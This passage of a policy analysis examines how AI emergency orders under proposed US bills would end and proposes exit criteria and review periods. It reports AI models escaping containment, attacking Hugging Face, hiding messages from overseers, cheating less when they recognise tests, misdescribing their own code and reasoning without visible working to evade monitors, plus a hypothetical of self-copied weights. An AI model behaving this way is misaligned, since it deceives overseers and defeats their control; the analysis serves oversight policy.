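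Congress would have even less control than it has under the NEA. Section 8 has no fast track, so a senator who opposed a renewal could not force a vote as Tim Kaine did on the energy emergency. Congress could end an order only by passing an ordinary law, which the president could veto. Section 8 also has no sunset clause, so although each order would expire, the power to issue orders would be permanent.

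Because the bill leaves Congress out, a deadlock or a long recess could not accidentally put a dangerous model back into service, as it could under an affirmative approval rule. But the bill leaves the decision to keep the order in force to the secretary alone, who works for the president. If the president sided with the developer, the secretary could let the order lapse by doing nothing, and Congress might hear about it a week later.

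### When the secretary must rescind an order

Every emergency order, including a provisional one, must state the criteria for rescinding it. If the developer could remove the danger by some corrective action, the order must also describe that action. The secretary must rescind all or part of the order when the developer has met the stated criteria or when the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk if the order were lifted.

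That risk test is well worded because it makes officials consider what the model would do if it came back into use, though they may not be able to measure this. The test also protects developers from criteria that turn out to be too strict, since the secretary must lift the order once the danger has gone, even if the developer has not met every condition.

The stated criteria can also restrict the secretary more than intended. Suppose an order requires the developer to fix a flaw that lets hackers take control of the model. The developer fixes it, but by then testers have discovered that the model can help design a virus. The secretary must still rescind the order, because its criteria have been met, and would need a new provisional order to address the virus risk. The bill allows a second order because the facts are materially different, but officials would have to act quickly to avoid a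 gap between the two.

The first criteria will often be poor, because a provisional order may come within hours of an incident, before anyone has tested the model properly. The final order, about a month later, is a chance to correct them. Nothing in section 8 prevents the final order from making the criteria stricter, so a developer could complete the repairs required by the provisional order and then be required to make new ones.

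A developer can apply for rescission at any time, and the secretary has 14 days to grant or refuse it, with written reasons. If the developer applies again without substantially new facts, the secretary can refuse without a full review. The bill provides no consequence for missing the deadline, so a developer that received no answer would probably have to ask a court to compel one.

Only the developer can apply to end an order. A hospital that relied on the model could not ask for its return, and a bank that feared another attack could not formally object. The bill also doesn't require public warning before an order ends, so a network operator might not learn of a dangerous model's return until after the secretary had released it.

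### Publication and notice to Congress

The secretary must publish every final order, renewal and rescission, after removing trade secrets and information that could endanger security. The public version must explain what kind of material the secretary removed and why. The secretary need not publish provisional orders or decisions refusing rescission, so customers might get no official explanation of why a model disappeared for the first 40 days or so.

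The commerce and judiciary committees of both houses of Congress would receive each order and renewal within three days, along with the reasons and any technical assessment, with some of this material in a classified annex if necessary. They would also receive a report on the use of the power at least every six months. This is better information than Congress gets about most national emergencies. It would be most useful in hearings, where the committees could compare each renewal with the last and ask officials what had changed.

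### The only route for federal officials

Time limits achieve little if an official can get the same result under another law, as South Africa's government did during COVID-19. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, can limit a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order under any other law would be unenforceable unless that law expressly referred to section 8, and the developer could sue to block it.

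After an order lapsed, the clause would stop a president from using the DPA or IEEPA to keep the model offline because of the same danger. It might also have changed what happened to Fable 5 in June, because the Commerce Department would have had to either issue an order with a 45-day limit and a hearing or argue that it was acting for a different reason.

The clause's weak point is that it applies only when the government acts wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it excludes lesser dangers. If officials described a model as a serious but not catastrophic threat to national security, they could still try to use export controls with no expiry date. The strictest time limits would then apply to the most dangerous models, and officials who wanted an indefinite restriction would have a reason to understate the danger. A court could examine whether the stated reason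 was the real one, but that would take time.

### Reactions to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte presented the bill as giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Lori Trahan's office, states that a final order under the emergency power "may be renewed only on a fresh finding".

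Several critics of the June draft preferred the July bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI company audits, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted improvements, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after its sponsors narrowed the ban on state laws, according to Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, was less enthusiastic and called for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI models after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

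Much of this debate was about state laws and audits. The rules for ending an emergency order have received less attention, although they would determine how long a company could go without its main product.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a company to use that ability after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

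The secretary's order could range from suspending certain users to a full shutdown. It would have no expiry date, and the bill has no rule for renewing or rescinding it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to reply. No reply would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

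If the company then spent four months repairing its model, it would have no right to a new decision, because both deadlines would have passed. The secretary could withdraw the order, but the bill would not require it, however good the repairs were. If the official did nothing, the model would stay offline under the AI Kill Switch Act, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the restriction would eventually end.

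The AI Kill Switch Act's legal trigger makes the problem worse, because an order depends on an incident having occurred, which will always be true. An order under the FRONTIER Act depends on a present danger, which can end. The nearest thing to a limit in the AI Kill Switch Act is a requirement that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A company could argue that an incident from last year was no longer immediate, but by then the bill's deadline for going to court would have passed.

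The bill also leaves unclear whether a shutdown order would forbid a restart. It lets the secretary order a company to "take action" and requires the company to confirm that it has done so. A company could argue that once it had shut the system down and reported this, it had complied and could turn the system back on. The department would surely disagree, and a court might well side with the department, but a bill about emergency shutdowns should settle the point.

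The bill has two useful requirements that section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lacks. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records of how it had operated, which officials would need when deciding whether the model was safe to restart. The company would also have to tell users about the order and how it might affect them.

The sponsors argue that the government needs a clear legal power of this kind. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Ted Lieu's office, they complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. They also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down, which is a different question from how long the government should be able to keep one off. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill,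 compared it to brakes, which allow cars to go fast. The bill has no rule for lifting a shutdown, and the comparison would reassure AI companies more if it did.

Some people worried about AI might reasonably prefer an order with no expiry date, because it cannot end through a missed deadline. The FRONTIER Act's compulsory rescission could be added to the AI Kill Switch Act without adding such a date. The model would then stay offline until someone showed that it was safe, and the company would have a way to show it.

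If Congress passed both bills as written, they would conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, so a developer could argue that a shutdown order was unenforceable. The government would reply that it was responding to a past incident, not an imminent risk. Congress could settle this before an emergency by adding a sentence to either bill.

### Two pauses that depend on later action

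Sanders's two bills would restrict a whole industry without any official first finding that a particular model was dangerous. Neither pause would have a fixed length.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed one or more laws meeting certain conditions. Among other conditions, those laws would have to ensure that the government approved AI products before release, that workers shared in the gains from AI, and that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. Even then, the moratorium would continue unless one of the laws expressly ended it.

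One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later law could end the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. Opponents could still block that law with a majority in the House or with 41 senators prepared to filibuster, and a president who supported the moratorium could veto it.

The bill's findings mention two other ways of ending a pause. A 2023 open letter called for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. A statement signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely. The bill's own moratorium has neither a fixed period nor a test of scientific opinion.

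Supporters see the moratorium as a way to make Congress act. Sanders wrote that Congress had done "virtually nothing" about AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A moratorium would give some of the country's richest companies a strong reason to want new AI laws, though they might find it cheaper to lobby for a simple repeal. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and raise costs, and said data centres supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023. Existing data centres could keep operating without upgrades, so the bill would do little about a dangerous model already in service.

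The pause on advanced AI development in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could end without another vote in Congress. According to a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, the pause would last until a new federal regulator was "up and running" and had established clear rules and processes for reviewing models. The separate ban on superintelligence would have no end date.

The summary does not specify who would decide when the regulator was ready. The president would have a great deal of influence because the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. A president who opposed the pause could quickly issue a few minimal rules and declare it over, while one who favoured it could spend years on the details. Senators could also cause delay. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. It would be harder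 to hasten or delay the end of the pause if the bill stated which rules the agency had to issue and who had to certify them.

The definition of superintelligence could also keep some existing models banned after the pause ends. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and a regulator might conclude that some models already meet that description.

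### The four bills compared

| Bill | What it stops | How the restriction ends | What happens if nobody acts | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | One developer's model | Lapse after 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final), rescission, or a court ruling | It ends | Introduced 23 July; sponsor has since revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One company's AI system | Voluntary withdrawal or a court ruling | It probably continues | Introduced 23 July; not passed |
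| Data centre moratorium | Building and upgrading AI data centres | A later law that expressly ends it | It continues | Announced in March; not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development | A new regulator is running and has rules | It continues | In a Senate committee since September; Sanders plans to reintroduce it |

### What happens in January

Any of these bills that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by September. Even the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by 17 September had not reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

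Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December, although he and Trahan were still talking. The new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Losing its lead Republican sponsor could matter more than any change to the text, because Trump could veto a bill that only Democrats supported.

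Two rival bills appeared in the same week. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Under this kind of licensing system, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it, so a developer that failed to get approval could not wait for a restriction to lapse. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt AI models almost immediately, but, as Hashim and colleagues point out, most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If its safety standards are among the delayed measures, the government could halt a model more than a year before it had agreed on standards for letting the model return.

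## How to tell that an AI emergency is over

One bad incident can justify halting an AI model, but letting the model return is harder to justify because officials need a way to tell that the reason for halting it has gone. The two American COVID-19 emergencies had no exit criteria, so the government chose an end date. In an AI emergency, officials could ask whether the incident is contained, whether the risk has fallen, whether safeguards are in place, or whether a permanent regulator has taken over. The answers can differ on the same day, since a developer might shut down every stray copy of a model without finding out how it escaped.

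### Four kinds of exit criteria

To decide whether an incident is contained, investigators would check whether any copy of the model is still running where it shouldn't be, whether the passwords it obtained still work, and whether they can account for everything it did. The developer holds most of the logs, so it would do much of this work itself, preferably alongside a government cybersecurity agency. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company investigated with the security firm CrowdStrike, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

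Containment is easy to declare too early. The OpenAI agents had been leaving messages for one another in an internal service for managing software packages. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident only after that service became unstable and stopped working. A quieter intrusion might have gone on for longer. Even when investigators have found everything, the fault that caused the incident may still be there.

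A fall in risk is harder to establish, because it concerns what the model would do next. Testers, ideally from a government body with no stake in the result, can measure what the model is able to do and how often it does things it shouldn't. The risk can also fall without any change to the model, if banks and hospitals fix the flaws it exploited. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. If officials lifted an order because defences had improved, they might have to reconsider once attackers caught up. The bigger worry is that the test results may be misleading.

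Safeguards are easier to check because an auditor can attack them and see whether they hold. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed independent verification organisations would assess the largest developers. After a developer described its repairs, the organisation would have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether they were adequate.

The commerce secretary must decide whether an imminent catastrophic risk remains, but the organisation's opinion would address whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could meet that standard while still posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Safeguards can also work exactly as described and still leave a gap that nobody thought to list.

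An emergency can end while the danger continues, if a permanent regulator is ready to deal with it. The WHO reached a similar conclusion about COVID-19 in 2023. Someone independent of the president should check that the regulator has rules in force, enough staff, and the legal power to stop a model without an emergency. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, could do this. The handover can fail because the regulator has little capacity to act, or because it takes over the emergency powers unchanged, so that the emergency ends only in name.

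Different restrictions need different criteria. A search of cloud companies' servers should stop when investigators are satisfied that the stray copies are gone, while an order keeping a model offline should depend on the risk and the safeguards. Only the declaration might reasonably wait for a regulator. If every measure had to wait for the same test, officials would face the problem HHS had with Medicaid and keep the whole emergency going for the sake of one part.

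### Why an AI danger doesn't recede

A model's abilities don't fade the way an epidemic does, and other developers soon build models that can do the same things. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

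An order against one model may therefore work for only a few months before a similar model is freely available. After that, the restriction protects fewer people, although the danger has grown. A developer would then have a strong argument for lifting it, which the FRONTIER Act might support in some cases. The bill counts a model's help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help is "not publicly available", and the developer could point to a free model that gives the same help. Officials could reply that another clause, which excludes publicly accessible information, doesn't count information that comes only from another AI model as publicly accessible. Under the developer's reading, an emergency could legally end just when it became uncontrollable, so Congress should settle which reading it wants.

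Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. The weights are a file, and a copy on a disconnected hard drive gives off no signal, so investigators can't prove that no copies remain, even when they have found no more. An exit condition that required proof that every copy had been destroyed would never be met.

### When a model recognises a test

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong (cheema, 2026), defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test than it does in real use, a clean result is weaker evidence of what will happen after officials lift an order.

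It is now close to routine for models to recognise tests. In one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. This need not change what a model does, and there is much less evidence on whether it does. Anthropic's own audit, which used tools that read a model's internal activity, found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

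One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1, the previous version, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. An official who had seen only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the line. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

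Bad test results are still informative. In July 2026 AISI gave another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An exit rule should do the same, so that a developer can't dismiss a failed test by saying the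 model knew it was only a test.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. Officials deciding whether to lift an order would have to choose between those explanations, and repeating the same tests wouldn't help them much.

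They could instead watch the model at work, usually by having a second AI system review its actions and written reasoning, but this is also becoming less reliable. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned that AI oversight was likely to erode unless developers and governments intervened. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), said that some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

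A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works best if the model has to write its reasoning down. AISI found that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI's agents also wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when the company told them a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

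Testers can partly make up for this by running each test with and without cues that it is a test, and treating a large difference in results as a failure. They can also replay recordings of real work, as OpenAI does with logs from its coding assistant. But they will still have to trust the model to some extent. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic based its conclusions partly on a belief that the model's ability to deceive did not "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". Anyone who certifies that a model is safe to return should have to state any such belief separately and give reasons for it.

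### What changed before work resumed

OpenAI has paused its most advanced training twice since the Hugging Face attack, and both restarts show how a company applies conditions it sets for itself. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on models it planned to release. Work resumed in stages. Many jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to a statement quoted by thenote.app. Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend.

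OpenAI also wrote a rule for when to stop again. Staff must immediately pause the training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

About a month later, another model got out. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the agent's work continued for about two and a half hours. That looks slower than the August rule allowed. KQED's report, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, noted that the pause that followed was the second in three months.

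OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Engineers investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, so that one wrong setting could no longer open a way out. On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed and that frontier training now ran without internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). If OpenAI's dates are right, the public heard about the restart about three weeks later.

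OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the new arrangements more fully. As 日本時事新聞 explains, three barriers now separate research models from the internet, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break through them. A central "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the Control Room fails. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use and another before public release.

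An outsider could check several of these things, for instance by ordering a halt and timing it. The promise in September was much vaguer, and the company alone decided when it was confident enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has since given four outside organisations, including METR, access to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organisations could also certify conditions under a government order, as long as the company couldn't decide what they examined.

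AISI handled its own restart more openly. After the July incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. Because AISI had named the changes in advance, anyone could compare them with the result. But AISI judged its own work, and its list didn't specify how much tighter the internet controls had to be.

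Anthropic's latest pause has not ended. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. A minimum delay makes time for that work but isn't evidence that it succeeded. Anthropic could publish such evidence before training begins. Amodei also said the company would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Outsiders could check that condition if they knew how much misuse the filters had to stop.

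### Scientific consensus and public support

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio signed, sets a far more demanding test for ending its proposed ban on developing the technology: strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement.

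Public support is the easier condition to measure. Polls could measure it, but their results would depend on the wording of the questions. A vote in the legislature would be more reliable, because members have to defend their votes afterwards, and requiring one would make the condition a form of affirmative approval.

It isn't obvious who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. Many of the best-informed researchers work for companies with a stake in the answer, but excluding them would lose much of the expertise. If 90% of experts had to agree, just over 10% could keep the ban in place permanently. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, could play a role similar to that of the international panel that reviews published climate research. But unlike climate scientists, who can measure the existing climate, experts on superintelligence would have to agree about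 a system nobody had been allowed to build, using tests on weaker systems.

Supporters could reply that the ban should work this way, because if experts can't agree that something so powerful is safe, nobody should build it. That position is reasonable for a whole technology, but it fits an emergency order against one model much less well, since hospitals and businesses may be waiting for the model and a scientific field rarely reaches consensus in weeks. Officials could instead ask a small panel a narrower question, such as whether this model would probably escape again under these safeguards, and publish the votes and dissents.

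### A worked example: a model copies itself

Suppose a developer discovers that a model in internal testing has copied its weights to rented servers at two cloud companies, where the copies are running. The government declares an emergency. It orders the developer to take the model offline and stop training its successors, and orders cloud companies to search for more copies. The orders could state five exit conditions. The numbers here are only illustrative:

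| Exit condition | Kind | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Every known copy is off, and unexplained data that left the developer's network adds up to less than a tenth of the size of the weights | Containment | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Cloud companies have searched for 30 days and found no new copy | Containment | The Commerce Department, from the companies' signed reports |
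| The escape route is closed, a team using an equally capable model has failed to find another in two weeks, and a surprise halt works within a minute | Safeguards | An outside assessor that the government chooses and pays |
| In 3,000 replays of the tasks that led to the escape, the model never tries to copy itself, whether or not the replays contain signs of a test | Fallen risk | Government AI testers, with AISI repeating a sample |
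| A permanent rule on monitoring models and reporting escapes is in force, with staff to enforce it | Permanent regulator | The GAO |

The condition on unexplained data counts the total because a model could send its weights out in small pieces. It would still miss a copy that somebody carried out on a drive, and the cloud searches would miss a copy running on private machines.

The figure of 3,000 replays comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If something never happens in a series of independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below three divided by the number of trials. Zero escapes in 3,000 replays would suggest a rate below one in a thousand. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of AISI's 43 runs, about a fifth, and 13 clean runs would be enough to rule out a rate that high. But the calculation holds only if the model behaves in replays as it does in use,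 which evaluation awareness puts in doubt. Even a rate of one in a thousand would be alarming in a model that people use millions of times a day. The replays can support a decision to lift restrictions, but only together with safeguards that would catch another attempt.

The government could then lift the restrictions in stages:

| Stage | What has to be certified first | What is allowed | What stays in force |
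|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Running the model in a sealed laboratory, only to investigate and repair it | All other restrictions |
| 2 | Known copies are off and the safeguards hold | Training and research without internet access | Ban on use by staff and customers; cloud searches |
| 3 | No new copies, and clean replays | Use by staff and approved customers, such as hospitals, with full monitoring | Ban on general release |
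| 4 | A month of stage 3 without an escape attempt | General release | The declaration, and a duty to report incidents |
| 5 | The permanent rule is in force | Whatever ordinary law allows | Nothing |

The laboratory exception has to apply from the first day, because an order that banned all use of the model would also ban the tests needed to end the order. The later stages resemble OpenAI's sequence of isolated research, staff use and public release, except that outsiders decide when the developer can move to the next stage.

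Restrictions should also be easy to reimpose. A confirmed attempt to escape could return the model to the previous stage at once, without a new declaration, and the developer could then ask for a quick hearing. Officials would probably lift restrictions sooner if they knew they could reverse a mistake. Publishing the model's weights should need a separate decision even after stage 4, because it can't be reversed the way a general release through the developer's own service can.

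The certifiers would establish whether the conditions are met, but the commerce secretary would still make the decision. To prevent delay, each stage could begin automatically a few days after certification unless the secretary published reasons against it.

Sometimes containment will be impossible, perhaps because a criminal group has the weights or has posted them online. The two containment conditions would then never be met, and the developer's own model would stay offline even though this would do nothing to stop the other copies. The order therefore needs to let CISA certify instead that further searching is unlikely to find more copies. Police and intelligence agencies would keep searching under ordinary law, and the developer could bring its model back online once the other conditions were met.

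### Precise or vague criteria?

If the criteria for ending an emergency are precise, a developer knows what to repair and a court can enforce them. Precise criteria also make it harder for officials to demand more each time the developer complies. But a developer can train a model to pass the stated test while the underlying problem remains in another form.

This can happen even if nobody intends it. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks built to catch cheating, it cheated in almost none of them, and its average cheating rate over the whole set was about 10%. The next best model cheated about three times as often. In some of the cases that the automatic grader marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own code in ways that mattered, but its explanations seemed honest, so the cases at first looked like grading errors. A model that was still deceiving its users would therefore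 have passed an exit condition based on the score alone, or a review based only on its explanations.

Precise criteria also go out of date. A year ago, it would have been sensible to require that a monitor read all of a model's written reasoning. That requirement now offers less protection, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. A developer could meet the requirement and return to service a model that the monitor couldn't properly supervise.

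Vague criteria avoid these problems but leave the outcome to whoever applies them. An official who fears blame may never find that there has been "meaningful progress", the phrase the WHO's experts used about COVID-19. A company eager to resume work may quickly decide that it is "confident". OpenAI restarted within about two weeks of the September incident. Its engineers may well have had good reason to be confident, but nobody outside the company could have checked the decision against the promise.

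Precise criteria seem best for things investigators can observe, such as whether a halt works, with the remaining risk left to a reasoned judgement. The FRONTIER Act has both but would let a model return based on either one. After an escape, requiring both would be safer, provided the secretary had to publish the evidence for refusing a return.

A safety case could support that judgement. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and regulators in aviation and nuclear power rely on them. The developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient, and reviewers can challenge any step, including the assumption that the model behaved normally in tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement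 learning run. OpenAI concedes that full safety cases are still an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Officials will sometimes need to change the criteria during an emergency. When they do, they should have to publish evidence that the old criterion has stopped working, and replace it rather than add another. The developer should be able to request a change on the same terms, since a criterion can become needlessly strict as well as too weak.

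## How long each period should run

Exit criteria are useful only if somebody checks whether they have been met, and a deadline is the most reliable way to make officials check. Existing deadlines range from 7 days for British emergency regulations, to 90 days for an American public health emergency, to a year under the National Emergencies Act. These round numbers were probably chosen more by custom than by calculation.

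Officials spend much of their time on renewals when periods are short, and a needed power has more chances to lapse by accident. Long periods leave restrictions in place well after the danger has passed.

### A formula for the trade-off

A simple formula illustrates how to balance the two, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose officials review an emergency every T days, each review costs c, and the danger lasts L days. They will hold about L/T reviews in that time, at a total cost of cL/T. The danger will usually end somewhere between two reviews, on average halfway, so the restrictions will continue for about T/2 days after they have stopped being useful. If each of those days costs h, the total expected cost is about

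cL/T + hT/2

A longer period reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2cL/h)

If the burden of one review is the unit (c = 1), and ten days of unneeded restrictions are as burdensome as one review, then each of those days counts as 0.1 (h = 0.1). For a danger that lasts 180 days, the best period is then √3600, or 60 days.

| Days between reviews | Cost of reviews | Cost of unneeded restrictions | Total |
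|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25.7 | 0.4 | 26.1 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 180 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 365 | 0.5 | 18.3 | 18.7 |

The total changes little near the best period. Choosing 90 days instead of 60 adds about 8% to it, while choosing a year triples it. Legislators therefore needn't argue for long about 60 days or 90, but they should examine any proposal for a year closely. Because the best period depends on a square root, getting one input wrong by a factor of four changes the period only by a factor of two.

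The hardest input to estimate is h. If an order keeps a large developer's main product offline, one unneeded day could easily cost more than a review. With h = 10, the best period is six days, too short for a proper review. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took 11 weeks. AISI can work faster, but when it tested one OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November, it published the results on 1 December, three weeks after testing began. If new tests take that long, officials who meet every week will usually have only old results to review.

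Officials do the work of each review, while the developer and its customers bear any restrictions that last longer than needed. An agency that chose its own period would therefore tend to choose one that was too long, which is a good reason for the law to set a maximum.

### The cost of an accidental lapse

The formula leaves out the largest risk, that a power lapses while people still need it. Suppose each renewal has a 2% chance of failing, because an official misses the date or Congress is deadlocked, and the harm from a lapse equals the cost of 150 reviews. Each renewal then adds an expected loss of 3 to its cost of 1, so c = 4. The best period doubles to 120 days, and the total cost rises to 12.

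Allowing a few days to correct a missed deadline could deal with this risk at a lower total cost than longer periods would. If the law keeps an order in force during those days, and this cuts the chance of failure to 0.2%, the best period falls back to about 68 days and the total cost to about 7.

The chance of a missed renewal also depends on who has to act. A secretary who can renew an order by signing a written finding will seldom miss the date, but Congress let the DPA lapse for six weeks in 2025 during an unrelated dispute. Officials could therefore review an order every 60 or 90 days, and Congress could vote once or twice a year.

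The formula stops being useful when the possible harm is catastrophic. If a lapse had only a one in 1,000 chance of happening but would do 100,000 times as much harm as a review costs, the best period would be about 600 days, more than three times as long as the danger, so there would in effect be no reviews. For a danger on that scale, it would be better to separate the review from the expiry date. Officials would still have to review the order every 60 days, but a missed review would send the case to a judge within days instead of releasing the model. Without a consequence like this, officials could ignore the review date, as Congress has ignored its duty to consider each emergency every six months.

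The formula also treats all reviews as equally good. Officials can lift a restriction too early after a few quiet weeks, or stop paying attention after many renewals. Frequent reviews make both mistakes more likely.

### How quickly evidence goes out of date

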